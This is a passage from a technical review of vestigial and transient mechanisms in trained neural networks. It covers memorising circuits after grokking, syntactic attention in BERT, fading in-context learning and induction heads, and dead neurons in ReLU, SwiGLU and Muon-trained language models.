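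P^(−2κ/(2 − κ))

For κ = 1 and norms of 2 and 1, the memorising circuit's share is a quarter of the generalising circuit's, which is again 20 per cent of the output. Varma and colleagues do not fix the total output, but this does not change the shares, because the training loss depends only on the total when the circuits agree on every training example. Their simulation used κ = 1.2 with the same norms, for which the formula gives the memorising circuit's share as one ninth.

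It is not entirely clear which of the theorem's cases applies to a real transformer. In the modular-addition network, the signal passes through at least four weight matrices in succession: the embedding, two in the MLP block and the one that produces the logits. The degree would therefore be at least four, which implies complete removal, yet the semi-grokked networks contained a mixture. Varma and colleagues also compared trained networks of equal norm across a range of training-set sizes. The ratio of the rule's contribution to the memorised one rose smoothly over six orders of magnitude, whereas the theorem predicts a jump.

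One possible reason is that real circuits share weights, such as the embedding, so the weight norm they need together is not simply the sum of what each needs alone. Another is that a memorising circuit is a collection of separate answers, so a network could keep some of them and use the rule for the rest. Varma and colleagues suggest something similar when they say that the rule may become stronger on a gradually growing number of inputs. Their measurement also has a known bias. It subtracts the rule's waves and counts whatever remains as memorised. On training examples, both circuits favour the same answer, so the measurement tends to attribute some of the memorisation to the rule.

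### When only memory gives the right training answer

The theorem assumes that both circuits fit the training examples equally well. Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) violated this assumption in *To Grok or Not to Grok*. They trained a two-layer network with 500 hidden neurons to add modulo 97, using half of all possible sums. In their main example, they replaced the answers to 35 per cent of the training sums with random ones. Modular addition cannot produce these corrupted answers, so the network could only fit them by memorising.

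Without weight decay, the network did both. It reached nearly 100 per cent accuracy on the training set, including the corrupted answers, and nearly 100 per cent on the test set. Doshi and colleagues then looked for a division of labour among the neurons. They split each neuron's weights into frequencies and computed the inverse participation ratio, which for a single set of weights is

IPR = Σ|u_f|⁴ / (Σ|u_f|²)²

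where u_f is the strength of frequency f. The ratio is 1 if a neuron's weights follow one frequency and 1/n if they are spread evenly over n frequencies. Neurons that implement the rule should have a high ratio and memorising neurons a low one. The neurons of the trained network did fall into two groups.

Pruning confirmed the division. When the researchers removed neurons one at a time, starting with those with the lowest ratio, accuracy on the corrupted examples fell steadily while test accuracy stayed high. Overall training accuracy settled near 65 per cent, the share of examples with correct labels. When they started with the highest-ratio neurons, test accuracy fell and accuracy on the corrupted examples stayed high.

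The memorising neurons in this network are not vestigial. Doshi and colleagues report accuracy rather than loss, but a network that stops reproducing a third of its training labels almost certainly has a higher training loss.

Adding weight decay still removed the low-ratio neurons. At a strength of 5, the network memorised only some of the corrupted examples, and at 15 it memorised none and had almost no low-ratio neurons left. In such runs, training accuracy first rose along with test accuracy and then dropped to the share of correct labels, so the network was giving the true answer even for sums whose training label was wrong. Weight decay had eliminated neurons that were still lowering the training loss, because their weights added more to the penalty than the neurons took off the loss. At a strength of 20, the network also lost the rule, as test accuracy reached 100 per cent and later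 fell to the level of guessing when all the weights shrank towards zero.

Doshi and colleagues got a different result with batch normalisation, a technique that standardises each neuron's output and multiplies it by a learned factor. Low-ratio neurons remained in roughly the same numbers, even in networks that no longer reproduced the corrupted answers, but they had smaller factors than the neurons that implement the rule. These low-ratio neurons come closest to being vestigial of all the parts in these experiments. To confirm that they are vestigial, one would have to show that the same neurons had memorised examples at an earlier checkpoint and that pruning them now leaves the training loss unchanged.

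The effect of batch normalisation may be specific to the two-layer network. In one-layer transformers and three-layer networks, memorisation and the rule coexisted under batch normalisation, and only weight decay made these models ignore the corrupted labels completely.

### Weaker decay, no decay and very long training

In Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, the question is how long grokking takes under different settings. Kataria trained networks with two hidden layers on modular addition and division, in 384 combinations of settings, and fitted a formula to the 297 runs that grokked within 150,000 steps:

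T ∝ λ^(−0.64) · η^(−0.50) · D^(−2.04) · H^(−0.27)

T is the number of steps before test accuracy passes 95 per cent, λ is the weight decay, η is the learning rate, D is the fraction of all possible sums that are in the training set, and H is the width of the network. Doubling the weight decay divides T by about 1.6, and doubling the data divides it by about 4.

The time unused weights take to shrink is inversely proportional to ηλ, so if that were the whole wait, the exponents on η and λ would both be −1. The weaker dependence suggests that other processes, such as the growth of the rule circuit, take up part of the wait. However, the fit leaves out runs that had not grokked by the cut-off. Many of these had weak weight decay, so the true dependence on λ may be stronger than −0.64.

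Nearly all runs grokked at a weight decay of 1 or more, compared with fewer than 60 per cent at 0.1. Kataria conjectures that the memorising solution is stable below a critical weight decay of about 1, however long training lasts. The many runs that grokked at 0.1 are evidence against a strict boundary, and the others may just have needed more training steps. Each combination of settings had only one run, which adds some uncertainty near the supposed boundary.

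Some networks grok without weight decay. The two-layer networks of Doshi and colleagues generalised without any explicit penalty, although the transformers of Nanda and colleagues grokked only with weight decay or dropout. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (Prakash and Martin, 2026) describes a three-layer network that learned to classify a small set of handwritten digits without weight decay. Its test accuracy began to rise long after it had fitted the training set. The norm of its weights increased throughout, so a general shrinking of the weights cannot have caused the improvement. Varma and colleagues accept that grokking of this kind shows their explanation is incomplete. They suspect that gradient descent is mildly biased towards efficient circuits, and that this bias adds to the effect of weight decay when there is any.

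Prakash and Martin then trained the same network about ten times longer. Test accuracy peaked at around a million steps and had fallen to 0.5 by ten million, while training accuracy stayed perfect. They describe this as a collapse to chance, although guessing among ten digits would give 0.1. Unlike ungrokking, the drop happened without any change to the training set, and weight decay made it smaller. They also report a late collapse in a transformer trained on modular addition.

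The collapse seems to have produced a new kind of memorisation rather than a return of the old memorising circuit. Prakash and Martin examined the eigenvalues of each weight matrix, which summarise how strongly it stretches its inputs in different directions. An exponent that describes how quickly the largest eigenvalues thin out averaged 4.0 before grokking and 1.1 after the collapse, so the two states looked quite different. After the collapse, the matrices also had unusually large eigenvalues that remained when the researchers shuffled the entries, which indicates that a few weights were extreme. They connect some of these with the memorisation of individual training examples.

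This evidence is indirect, since an eigenvalue does not identify a circuit. It also comes from a preprint that relies on a tool one of its two authors developed. Independent replication would make it more convincing.

### How complete the removal is

With correct labels, plenty of data, strong weight decay and enough training, hardly any of the memorising circuit remains. Varma and colleagues examined one randomly chosen run of this kind. By epoch 4,000, the memorising circuit's contribution to the right answers on the training set was close to zero. Test loss continued to fall, probably because the circuit's wrong answers to unseen sums were still fading. In Nanda and colleagues' finished networks, everything outside the key frequencies together added less than 2 × 10⁻⁷ to the test loss, and the memorising circuit can account for only part of that.

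Some or all of the memorising circuit also remains under other conditions. If the training set is near or below the critical size, the circuit remains because it is still an efficient way to fit the data. If some labels are wrong and weight decay is weak, it remains because nothing else can fit those labels. In both cases it lowers the training loss, so it is not vestigial.

The third condition, correct labels without weight decay, is the most promising place to look for a true vestige, because the rule makes the memorised answers unnecessary and no penalty removes them. Such a circuit might still not meet the strict definition, since under the usual classification loss any extra push towards the right answer slightly lowers the training loss, however confident the network already is. To find out, an experimenter would have to ablate the memorising part after grokking and check whether the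 loss on the training examples rises.

Modular addition is an unusually simple case because its circuits fall into two groups with very different efficiencies. Varma and colleagues expect networks trained on realistic tasks to contain many circuits with a broad range of efficiencies and learning speeds. Weight decay could still weaken the inefficient circuits in such a network, but there might be no sudden jump in test accuracy to show when this happened.

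## Attention mechanisms that help early in training and fade later

Some attention heads seem to matter more early in a language model's training than in the finished model. A model may stop showing a mechanism's effects because training has removed the mechanism from the weights, because the mechanism is intact but unused, which would make it vestigial, or because it still works but in a smaller role.

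### Syntactic attention in BERT

BERT is a language model trained to predict hidden tokens, which make up 15 per cent of each passage, from the words on both sides. Some of its attention heads attend mainly between grammatically linked words. In "builds ugly nests", one head may connect "ugly" with "nests", the noun it modifies, and another may connect "nests" with its verb, "builds". *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) calls this pattern syntactic attention structure.

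The syntactic attention score is based on treating a sentence as a tree in which each word has one parent, the word it modifies. A head's predicted parent for a word is the other word with the strongest attention link to it, in either direction. For each type of grammatical relation, the score uses the head that predicts best. The score is the share of words in 1,000 newspaper documents whose parent is predicted correctly.

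BERT's loss fell steeply between about steps 20,000 and 30,000. The score rose sharply as this drop began, then levelled off. Shortly afterwards, the model improved abruptly on BLiMP, a grammar test made of sentence pairs. For example, the model must give "These patients do respect themselves" a higher probability than "These patients do respect himself".

The order of events suggests that grammatical ability depends on syntactic attention. To test this, Chen and colleagues added a term to the loss:

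loss = prediction loss + λ · Σ γ(i, j)

The sum runs over all grammatically linked pairs of words, and γ(i, j) is the strongest attention any head gives between words i and j, summed over both directions. A positive λ suppresses syntactic attention and a negative λ promotes it. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Syntactic attention | Loss, step 100,000 | BLiMP, step 100,000 | Loss, step 300,000 | BLiMP, step 300,000 |
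|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 1.55 | 0.75 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 | 2.17 | 0.77 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 | 1.76 | 0.62 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 | 1.55 | 0.76 |

Suppressing syntactic attention throughout training raised the loss and lowered the grammar score. Promoting it lowered the loss early in training but raised it later. Suppressing it for only the first 3,000 steps gave a slightly lower loss at step 100,000, but this advantage had disappeared by step 300,000.

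The effect of longer suppression depended heavily on when it ended. Suppressed models had their own early, sudden drop in loss at about step 6,000, when they seem to have learned to use more distant words. Lifting the penalty during this drop produced the worst models. When the researchers lifted it well after the drop, the usual surge in syntactic attention never came, and the loss stayed above that of an ordinary model.

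### Why syntactic attention can look unimportant at the end of training

Chen and colleagues also compared 25 publicly released copies of BERT, each trained from a different random start. The copies with higher syntactic attention scores did not have lower test loss or better grammar. Someone who studied only these finished models might reasonably conclude that syntactic attention was a by-product.

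One explanation is that a model needs a certain amount of syntactic attention and gains nothing from more. If all 25 copies had passed that threshold, the remaining differences between them would not predict performance. The promotion runs fit this explanation, because their grammar improved before the syntactic attention score levelled off. Chen and colleagues also think that models eventually develop other ways to represent some of the same grammatical information.

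An attention head that helped early in training could be vestigial and yet appear essential in an ablation. Suppose the head adds 3 to some value in the residual stream and a later component subtracts 3, so that together they have no effect. Removing only the head leaves the value 3 too low, which may seriously damage the model's performance, even though removing both would do no harm.

There is no direct evidence that syntactic attention in BERT became vestigial. The score levelled off instead of falling, so training did not dismantle the structure, at least in the first 300,000 steps. The model probably still uses it. Chen and colleagues cite Voita and colleagues (2019), who found that pruning heads with specialised roles from a trained model did more damage than pruning other heads.

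The suppression experiments leave partly open whether a model that has already learned grammar still needs syntactic attention, because every penalty began at step 0. A penalty that began at step 100,000, like the late penalties on class-selective neurons, would show this. The score also doesn't track individual heads. It uses the best head for each type of link, so it could stay constant even if one head replaced another in that role.

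### How an induction head works

In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a pattern from its input and apply it without changing its weights. The best-known mechanism for it is the induction head, which *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) defines as an attention head that predicts B after the sequence A B … A.

Given the text "Vera Novak met Vera", with each word as one token, a model can use two attention heads in different layers to predict "Novak" next, even if the name never appeared in its training data.

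1. In the first layer, a previous-token head at "Novak" attends to the token before it. It adds to the stream at "Novak" the information that "Vera" came just before.
2. In the second layer, the induction head at the final "Vera" compares that token with the information stored at each earlier position. The best match is at "Novak", where the stored information is "preceded by Vera".
3. The induction head therefore attends to "Novak" and copies it to the output, which raises the probability of "Novak" as the next token.

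At each earlier position, an attention head produces a key and a value. The key determines how well that position matches the current query, and the value is what the head copies if it attends there. In this example, the key at "Novak" depends on the first-layer previous-token head, and the value is "Novak". The induction head is useless without the previous-token head, so a change in the first layer alone can disable the mechanism.

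### In-context learning that disappears

Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) found in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* that small transformers often acquire in-context learning and later lose it, whereas researchers had previously assumed that models would keep it. The team trained a 12-layer transformer on sequences of eight labelled images of handwritten characters, followed by a ninth image for the model to label. Three of the eight showed the same character as the ninth, and each character kept the same label throughout training. The model could therefore either copy the label from the sequence or memorize all 1,600 labels.

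To see which it was doing, they tested it on sequences where the two characters had the arbitrary labels 0 and 1. Memorised labels don't help here, and guessing scores 50 per cent. Accuracy rose early in training and later fell, while the training loss continued to go down. An earlier study missed the decline because it stopped after 500,000 steps, before the peak.

This is roughly grokking in reverse, since the model moves from a general method to memorised answers. Weight penalties favour the general method in both cases. With moderate L2 regularisation, which penalises squared weights, in-context learning persisted for as long as the researchers trained the model. They infer that the in-context circuit has a smaller weight norm than the weights that store the memorised labels. Penalising either the MLP layers or the image encoder preserved in-context learning, but penalising only the attention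 layers did not, which suggests that the penalty works by limiting memorisation.

In-context learning faded even without weight decay. Unused weights do not change under those conditions, so if a mechanism fades, its weights must still have been affecting the loss.

The 2023 experiments measured the model's answers but did not track its attention heads, so they are only indirect evidence that the mechanism broke down. If the induction circuit still worked and memorised answers were merely overriding it, the model should still have done well on the test with labels 0 and 1, where memorisation does not bias it toward either label. The circuit therefore probably did not survive intact, but the experiments do not show which parts changed.

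### What happened to the heads

*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the effect in a transformer small enough to examine in detail. The model had two layers, each with eight attention heads, and no MLP blocks. Each sequence contained two labelled images and a third image to label, drawn from 12,800 classes.

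Suppose the sequence is A₁ 24 B₁ 25 A₂, where A₁ and A₂ are different drawings of the same character, so the right answer is 24. The researchers could tell the model's strategies apart by swapping the labels, which gives A₁ 25 B₁ 24 A₂. A model that copies from context answers 25, while one that relies on the pairing it learned in training answers 24. The model mostly gave the copied answer early in training and the learned one at the end. Both strategies were present between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences.

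The final strategy used both memory and context. The model had learned that character A goes with 24, but it could give that answer only if 24 appeared somewhere in the sequence. When the correct label was present, even next to the wrong image, the model chose it over the other label 98.7 per cent of the time. When it was missing, accuracy was 0.08 per cent, even after much longer training.

The switch happened almost entirely in the first layer. While the model was using in-context learning, first-layer heads at a label attended to the image before it, just as the previous-token head does in "Vera Novak". Later, they attended to the label itself. The second-layer heads still compared the new image with the information stored at each label, attended to the best match and copied that label. Singh and colleagues suspect that after the switch, the first layer turns each label into something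 like a typical image of its class, but they could not verify this.

They confirmed that the change happened in the first layer by combining weights from different checkpoints. Replacing the second layer of earlier checkpoints with the one from the end of training barely changed their behaviour, except at the very start of training. Freezing the first layer at its state from a given checkpoint stopped the model's behaviour from changing after that point.

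Both layers stayed in use. Training gave the first-layer heads a new function, which disabled in-context learning, while the second-layer induction heads continued to work as part of the new strategy. At the end of training, cutting the first layer's influence on the second layer's keys reduced accuracy from 98.7 to 57.5 per cent (chance is 50), and cutting its influence on the values reduced it to 59.3 per cent.

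The final strategy does not strictly require two layers, since a one-layer transformer learned it equally well. However, the evidence suggests that the two-layer model's earlier in-context learning is not the only reason it depends on its first layer. When the researchers trained a model on sequences that ruled out in-context learning, its second layer still became suitable for in-context learning for a while. Preventing the first layer from attending to previous tokens also had little effect on how the final strategy developed.

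This study tracked individual heads by plotting their attention patterns across training, and it includes ablations at earlier checkpoints. First-layer heads 1, 4 and 7 supplied the previous-token attention in the main run. Removing them around the peak reduced in-context learning to chance. But when the researchers retrained the model from the same starting weights without these heads, in-context learning still appeared, slightly later. At the end of training, they ablated the first layer only as a whole, so the contribution of each of the three heads to the final strategy is unknown.

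### Why the old strategy appeared at all, and why it left no vestige

In-context learning seems to have developed quickly because the final strategy needed many of the same components. When trained on data that required in-context learning, a new model made little progress for a long time, but it learned quickly if its second layer was copied from the end of the original run and kept fixed. The induction heads could therefore still support in-context learning long after the original model had stopped using them for it.

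Singh and colleagues summarise their account in a toy model with four vectors:

loss = (‖a\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − a⊗b⊗c‖² + μ) · ‖d\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − d⊗b⊗c‖² + α‖a⊗d‖²

The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every entry of one vector by every entry of the next, and the starred vectors are the targets. Vector a represents the first layer's previous-token attention, and d represents the self-attention that replaces it. Vectors b and c represent the second layer, which both strategies use. In the simulations, a had 20 entries and d had 160, which made d slower to learn.

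When μ and α are both 0.1, a approaches its target first. This cannot bring the loss to zero, because the first bracket never falls below μ. Once d reaches its target, the product becomes zero, and the last term pushes a to zero. When μ is 0, the faster strategy is enough on its own, so a stays and d fades.

The paper does not discuss the case α = 0. In that case, once d, b and c reach their targets, the loss is zero for any value of a. The gradient on a is also zero, so a stays where it was, as an exact vestige. In the toy model, the competition term alone therefore determines whether the old mechanism disappears or remains unused. The researchers added this term to match what they saw in the first layer.

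Real attention heads have an obvious source of such competition, because a head's attention weights from each position sum to 1. A head that attends more to the current token therefore has less attention left for the previous one. A mechanism with its own components would not have this constraint and might be more likely to leave a vestige.

The toy model also led to a successful prediction. In-context learning may be slightly less accurate than matching an image to a fixed label, because it has to match two different drawings of a character. When the researchers removed this disadvantage by using the same drawing both times, in-context learning persisted in the small model and showed no sign of fading in a 12-layer one.

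These results come from artificial data and depend on the details of the model. In some two-layer transformers with MLP blocks, in-context learning disappeared and later returned, so a strategy that looks final may still change.

### A temporary solution in regression transformers

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) found a similar reversal in a task with numbers instead of labels. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, they trained two-layer transformers on sequences of 16 pairs (x, y), where each x was a list of eight numbers and y was a weighted sum of them plus noise. The weights, called the task, stayed the same within a sequence, and the model had to infer them from the earlier pairs. The training tasks came from a fixed set of M tasks.

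A model can solve this with ridge regression, a standard formula that works for any task:

estimate = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹XᵀY

Here X and Y hold the earlier pairs, σ² is the noise variance, and I is the identity matrix. The model can also memorise the M training tasks and average them, giving the most weight to those that best fit the earlier pairs.

In a one-dimensional example, suppose the training tasks are slopes of 1 and 3, σ² is 0.125, and the model has seen one pair, x = 1 and y = 2.6. Ridge regression estimates a slope of 2.6/1.125, or 2.31. The memorising method estimates almost exactly 3, which is better if the true slope is 1 or 3. If the true slope is 2.6, further examples bring ridge regression close to it, while the memorising method stays at 3.

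For intermediate values of M, the transformers first moved towards ridge regression and later towards the memorising method. Their loss on new tasks fell and then rose. Carroll and colleagues attribute this to a changing trade-off between loss and complexity, in which the simpler solution comes first and the more accurate one later replaces it. They support this explanation with estimates of the models' complexity.

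The predictions and complexity estimates describe the network as a whole, so they do not show what happened to particular heads. The higher loss on new tasks shows that ridge regression no longer determines the output, but it does not show whether the components that computed the regression were dismantled, reused or left in place.

### Induction heads in larger language models

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 language models with between 70 million and 7 billion weights. The output of function-vector heads represents the task that a prompt demonstrates, such as naming a country's capital. Adding the average output of these heads while a model processes a prompt with scrambled answers can make the model perform the task anyway. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) found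 that some but not all of the heads that contribute most to function vectors in GPT-J behave like induction heads.

Yin and Steinhardt replaced the outputs of attention heads with their means and measured how well the models completed tasks after ten examples. To separate the effects of induction heads and function-vector heads, they kept the top 2 per cent of function-vector heads when removing induction heads, and vice versa. In models with more than a billion weights, removing induction heads did about as little damage as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads did much more.

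Induction heads still seem to help the finished models with ordinary text, even if they add little to learning a task from examples, so this result does not make them vestigial. Yin and Steinhardt also measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of an ordinary text than the 50th. In models with more than 345 million weights, removing induction heads affected this improvement more than removing function-vector heads did, although the gap narrowed in larger models.

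In seven Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Yin and Steinhardt followed individual heads through eight checkpoints and measured each head's induction score, the share of its attention on the token to copy in a repeated random sequence. Many heads that became function-vector heads began with high induction scores, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. Heads that finished as strong induction heads had low function-vector scores throughout.

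As in the two-layer transformer, training seems to have given existing heads a new function. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction is a step toward the more complex mechanism and that these heads gradually stop performing it. They also consider the possibility that the heads still perform induction alongside other work, which would lower the score by spreading their attention over more tokens.

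The data do not show which is right. They also do not show directly that models rely less on induction heads as training proceeds, because Yin and Steinhardt ablated heads only in finished models. Their accuracy curves support this indirectly, since learning from examples began to improve around when induction heads appeared, well before function-vector heads appeared. Removing the same induction heads at steps 8,000 and 143,000 would measure the change in reliance, and the public Pythia checkpoints make this possible.

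## Neurons that never fire in language models

A neuron that never fires has no function on the inputs tested. It differs in this from the first-layer heads in the small transformer that lost its in-context learning, which took on a new function when they lost their old one. Neurons that never fire are easy to count in ReLU networks because their output is exactly zero, and a single layer of a large language model can contain more than twenty thousand of them. They are vestigial only if they lowered the loss before they stopped firing, which can't be determined from the finished model.

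### Dead neurons in the OPT models

OPT is a family of openly released language models with 125 million to 66 billion weights and ReLU in their MLP blocks. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) ran more than 20 million tokens of text through these models and recorded which MLP neurons ever fired. The text included Wikipedia articles, mathematics problems, computer code, Reddit posts, legal documents, biomedical abstracts and proceedings of the European Parliament.

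In some layers of the 66-billion-parameter model, more than 70 per cent of neurons never fired. These dead neurons were all in the first half of the network. Larger models had a higher share of dead neurons, and their live neurons also fired less often. Only the 350-million-parameter model had no dead neurons. It applies layer normalisation, a rescaling step, after each attention and MLP block, whereas the other models apply it before. This is only one model, but it suggests that details of the architecture affect whether neurons die.

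Voita and colleagues argue that the dead neurons are in early layers because these layers deal mostly with shallow patterns, such as particular words, which are limited in number. A wide layer can give many of these patterns a neuron each and still have neurons left over. In the largest model, 5,351 neurons respond to between one and five tokens, usually variants of one word, such as "weather" and "Weather". Later layers have to represent far more concepts than they have neurons, so they use every neuron.

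The researchers leave open whether the silent neurons can never fire or respond to patterns too rare to appear in the sample. A neuron that fires at random on one token in 100 million has a chance of roughly 82 per cent (e^(−0.2)) of staying silent throughout a sample of 20 million tokens. Yet it would have fired about 1,800 times during training, since OPT models train on 180 billion tokens. A neuron that fires on one token in a million would almost certainly have fired in the sample. Repeating the count on larger samples would help to settle the matter, because the number of apparently dead neurons should keep falling if many of them respond to rare patterns.

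While looking for dead neurons, the researchers also found some that fire only at the first few positions of a text. They would have counted these as dead too if they had discarded the beginning of every text.

### Why a silent neuron gets no gradient

An MLP neuron has incoming weights w, a bias b and outgoing weights v. For an input x, it computes z = w·x + b, applies ReLU to get its output h, and adds h·v to the output of the MLP block, y. The chain rule gives the gradients for one example:

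∂L/∂w = (∂L/∂h) · r · x

∂L/∂b = (∂L/∂h) · r

∂L/∂v = h · (∂L/∂y)

Here r is the slope of ReLU, which is 1 when z is positive and 0 when z is negative. If z is negative on every training example, r and h are always 0, and so are all three gradients. The gradients therefore change neither the incoming nor the outgoing weights. Even if the network would gain a lot from the neuron firing, ∂L/∂h is always multiplied by zero.

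Weight decay still shrinks a dead neuron's incoming weights, but this cannot switch the neuron on if the bias shrinks by the same factor. For a given input x, multiplying the weights w and bias b by a positive factor multiplies z = w·x + b by that factor, so its sign stays the same. For example, if the weights are 2 and −3, the bias is −1, and both inputs are 1, then z is 2 − 3 − 1 = −2. Halving the weights and bias only raises z to −1. Some training set-ups apply decay to weights but not to biases, and a neuron with a positive bias can then recover. If w·x is −3 and b is 1, then z is −2, but once the weights have shrunk to a quarter of their size, z is −0.75 + 1 = 0.25.

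A change in the inputs can also revive a neuron. If the two inputs in the first example change from 1 and 1 to 2 and 0.5, the sum becomes 4 − 1.5 − 1 = 1.5, and the neuron fires. Training changes a neuron's inputs because it also updates the embeddings and all the earlier layers. Once the neuron fires on some example, it receives a gradient again.

### When neurons fall silent

A dead neuron in a finished model may have been silent from the start because of its random initial weights, or a large update early in training may have killed it. Suppose a neuron has weights 0.3 and 0.2, a bias of 0 and inputs that are never negative. When both inputs are 1, it outputs 0.5. If the gradient of the loss with respect to that output, ∂L/∂h, is 8 and the learning rate is 0.1, one step lowers both weights and the bias by 0.8, to −0.5, −0.6 and −0.8. The neuron can then never fire on such inputs. With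 a learning rate of 0.01, it would still fire on this example after the step. *Maxwell's Demon at Work* (2024), a paper on pruning, credits Evci (2018) with noticing a connection between the learning rate and the rate at which neurons die.

A neuron that never fires in a trained model may have lowered the loss for a time before it stopped firing. Researchers have to follow the model through training to find out whether this happened.

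Wild and Anderson (2024), in *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers*, did this with a six-layer language model that had 32,768 ReLU neurons in each MLP block. They trained it for a million steps and recorded which neurons fired at least once in a batch of 8,192 tokens. The table gives percentages of each layer's neurons. The "silent both times" column follows from the paper's other figures.

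| Layer | Firing in first batch | Fell silent | Began firing | Silent both times | Firing at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.0 | 83.8 | 0.05 | 3.0 | 13.2 |
| 2 | 93.2 | 15.6 | 1.7 | 5.1 | 79.3 |
| 3 | 90.9 | 22.5 | 2.6 | 6.5 | 71.0 |
| 4 | 89.0 | 20.2 | 4.3 | 6.7 | 73.1 |
| 5 | 88.2 | 10.6 | 8.5 | 3.3 | 86.1 |
| 6 | 87.5 | 3.8 | 12.2 | 0.3 | 95.6 |

Most of the silent neurons in the first layer were active at first. In the last layer, more neurons became active than fell silent, so a neuron that is silent in one batch can become active later.

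Few neurons stopped firing in the first 8,000 steps. The number firing in the first layer then dropped steeply, and by about step 50,000 the number in every layer had stabilised. Wild and Anderson argue that this timing counts against accidental death, because the learning rate peaked at step 5,000, before most of the losses. But if the learning rate followed a cosine curve down to zero over the whole million steps, it was still above 99 per cent of its peak at step 50,000, which weakens their argument. Their own comparison of learning rates also shows some effect. With a peak rate of 0.001, 37.4 per cent of the first layer was firing at the end, compared with 13.3 per cent at 0.003 and 19.9 per cent at 0.005. The differences between layers are better evidence against accidental death, which would not obviously explain why most of the first layer stopped firing while the number firing in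 the last layer rose.

In the first layer, 13.3 per cent of neurons fired anywhere in the batch, and 4.1 per cent fired on an average token. A live neuron there therefore fired on about 31 per cent of tokens, compared with about 3 per cent in the last layer. In OPT, by contrast, the layers with the most dead neurons were the ones whose live neurons fired most rarely. Voita and colleagues attribute this to neurons reserved for particular words, which may explain the sparse early layers of large models but can't explain a layer whose live neurons fire this often.

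Wild and Anderson also tested whether the silent neurons still mattered. At step 50,000, they listed the neurons that had not fired in the current batch, about 30 per cent of the total, and forced their outputs to zero for the rest of training. Accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of an ordinary run, whereas zeroing the same number of randomly chosen neurons made performance collapse. A single batch is a small sample, and a neuron that fires on one token in 50,000 would be silent in about 85 per cent of such batches. The test partly makes up for this, because removing the listed neurons should have reduced accuracy if many of them fired rarely but were important.

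It is still unclear whether the neurons were useful before they stopped firing. Firing in the first batch doesn't show that a neuron is useful, because the weights are still random. One could test for earlier usefulness by repeating the run from the same starting weights, disabling at step 8,000 the neurons known to stop firing later, and checking whether the loss rises immediately. If it did, the first layer of this model would contain thousands of vestigial neurons; otherwise, they would be neurons that training never put to use.

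In another set of models, neurons died much earlier. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 2 billion weights and penalised the size of neuron outputs, because silent neurons save computation. Each neuron multiplies a ReLU output by a second weighted sum, so it is silent whenever the ReLU output is zero. They counted a neuron as dead if it did not fire during a training step of about a million tokens. At the penalty they recommend, more than 30 per cent of neurons were dead, and the count settled after about 1,000 steps.

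Delaying the penalty left almost no dead neurons. That run had no penalty for the first 5,000 steps and a gradually increasing one over the next 5,000. The learning rate peaked at step 600, before the penalty began, so a high learning rate alone was not enough to kill many neurons. It seems more likely that the early penalty silenced neurons before they had learned anything useful, and that they stayed silent because they received no gradient. That would make them dead but not vestigial, since they had no useful function to lose.

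### Counting dead neurons in current models

Most recent language models do not use plain ReLU neurons. *Prox* (2026), a paper on making MLP blocks cheaper to run, lists Llama-3, Qwen3 and Mistral among the models that use SwiGLU. A SwiGLU neuron has two sets of incoming weights, a and c, and its output is

h = SiLU(a·x) · (c·x), where SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z))

SiLU is a smooth function that resembles ReLU but does not become exactly zero for negative inputs. At z = −5, its value is about −0.033 and its slope about −0.027. The neuron multiplies this value by c·x, so it outputs −0.067 if c·x is 2 and −3.3 if c·x is 100. It receives some gradient in either case. Google's Gemma models use GeGLU. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) explains that GeGLU differs from SwiGLU only in replacing SiLU with a similar smooth function.

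A test for outputs of exactly zero therefore finds no dead neurons in these models, whether or not the neurons do anything useful. Cetin and colleagues trained two versions of a model without the penalty, each with 1.5 billion weights and 5,632 neurons per layer. On an average token, 911 neurons per layer were active in the ReLU version, while all 5,632 had non-zero outputs in the SiLU version.

A neuron with a negative output still changes the residual stream, so counting every zero or negative output as off misclassifies some active neurons. Which neurons count as off also depends heavily on the input. In *Sharing Matters*, Wang, Haddow and colleagues (2024) applied this rule to BLOOMZ-7B, a multilingual model, and compared its neurons across translations of the same question into ten languages. Many neurons were off in all ten languages for a given question, but fewer than 10 per cent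 of those stayed off for every question in the test set.

Dewulf, Pai and colleagues (2026), in *Aurora*, propose a definition that does not depend on exact zeros. They call a component dead if, throughout training, it receives both a small gradient and small updates. Their subject is Muon, an optimiser that has become popular for large language models. Muon treats the recent average gradient of a weight matrix as a single object, M, and evens out how strongly it acts in different directions before using it as the update. Each row of an incoming weight matrix belongs to one neuron, and the length of a neuron's row in the update obeys

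length of row in update ≤ (length of row in M) / σ

where σ is the smallest factor by which M stretches any direction. Suppose a matrix has four times as many rows as columns. A typical row of the update then has length 0.5. If σ is 1 and a neuron's row in M has length 0.01, its row in the update has length at most 0.01, a fiftieth of the typical size. The neuron learns slowly, so it contributes little and goes on receiving small gradients. In the models they trained with Muon, many neurons fell into this state early and never recovered.

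Dewulf and colleagues looked for the same effect in two released models that other groups had trained with Muon. They could not observe the original training, so they froze the weights and collected gradients over 1,000 steps. For the first model, they counted a neuron as dead if its average activation was below 5 per cent of the layer's median and its share of the update, measured by squared length, was below 1 per cent of the average.

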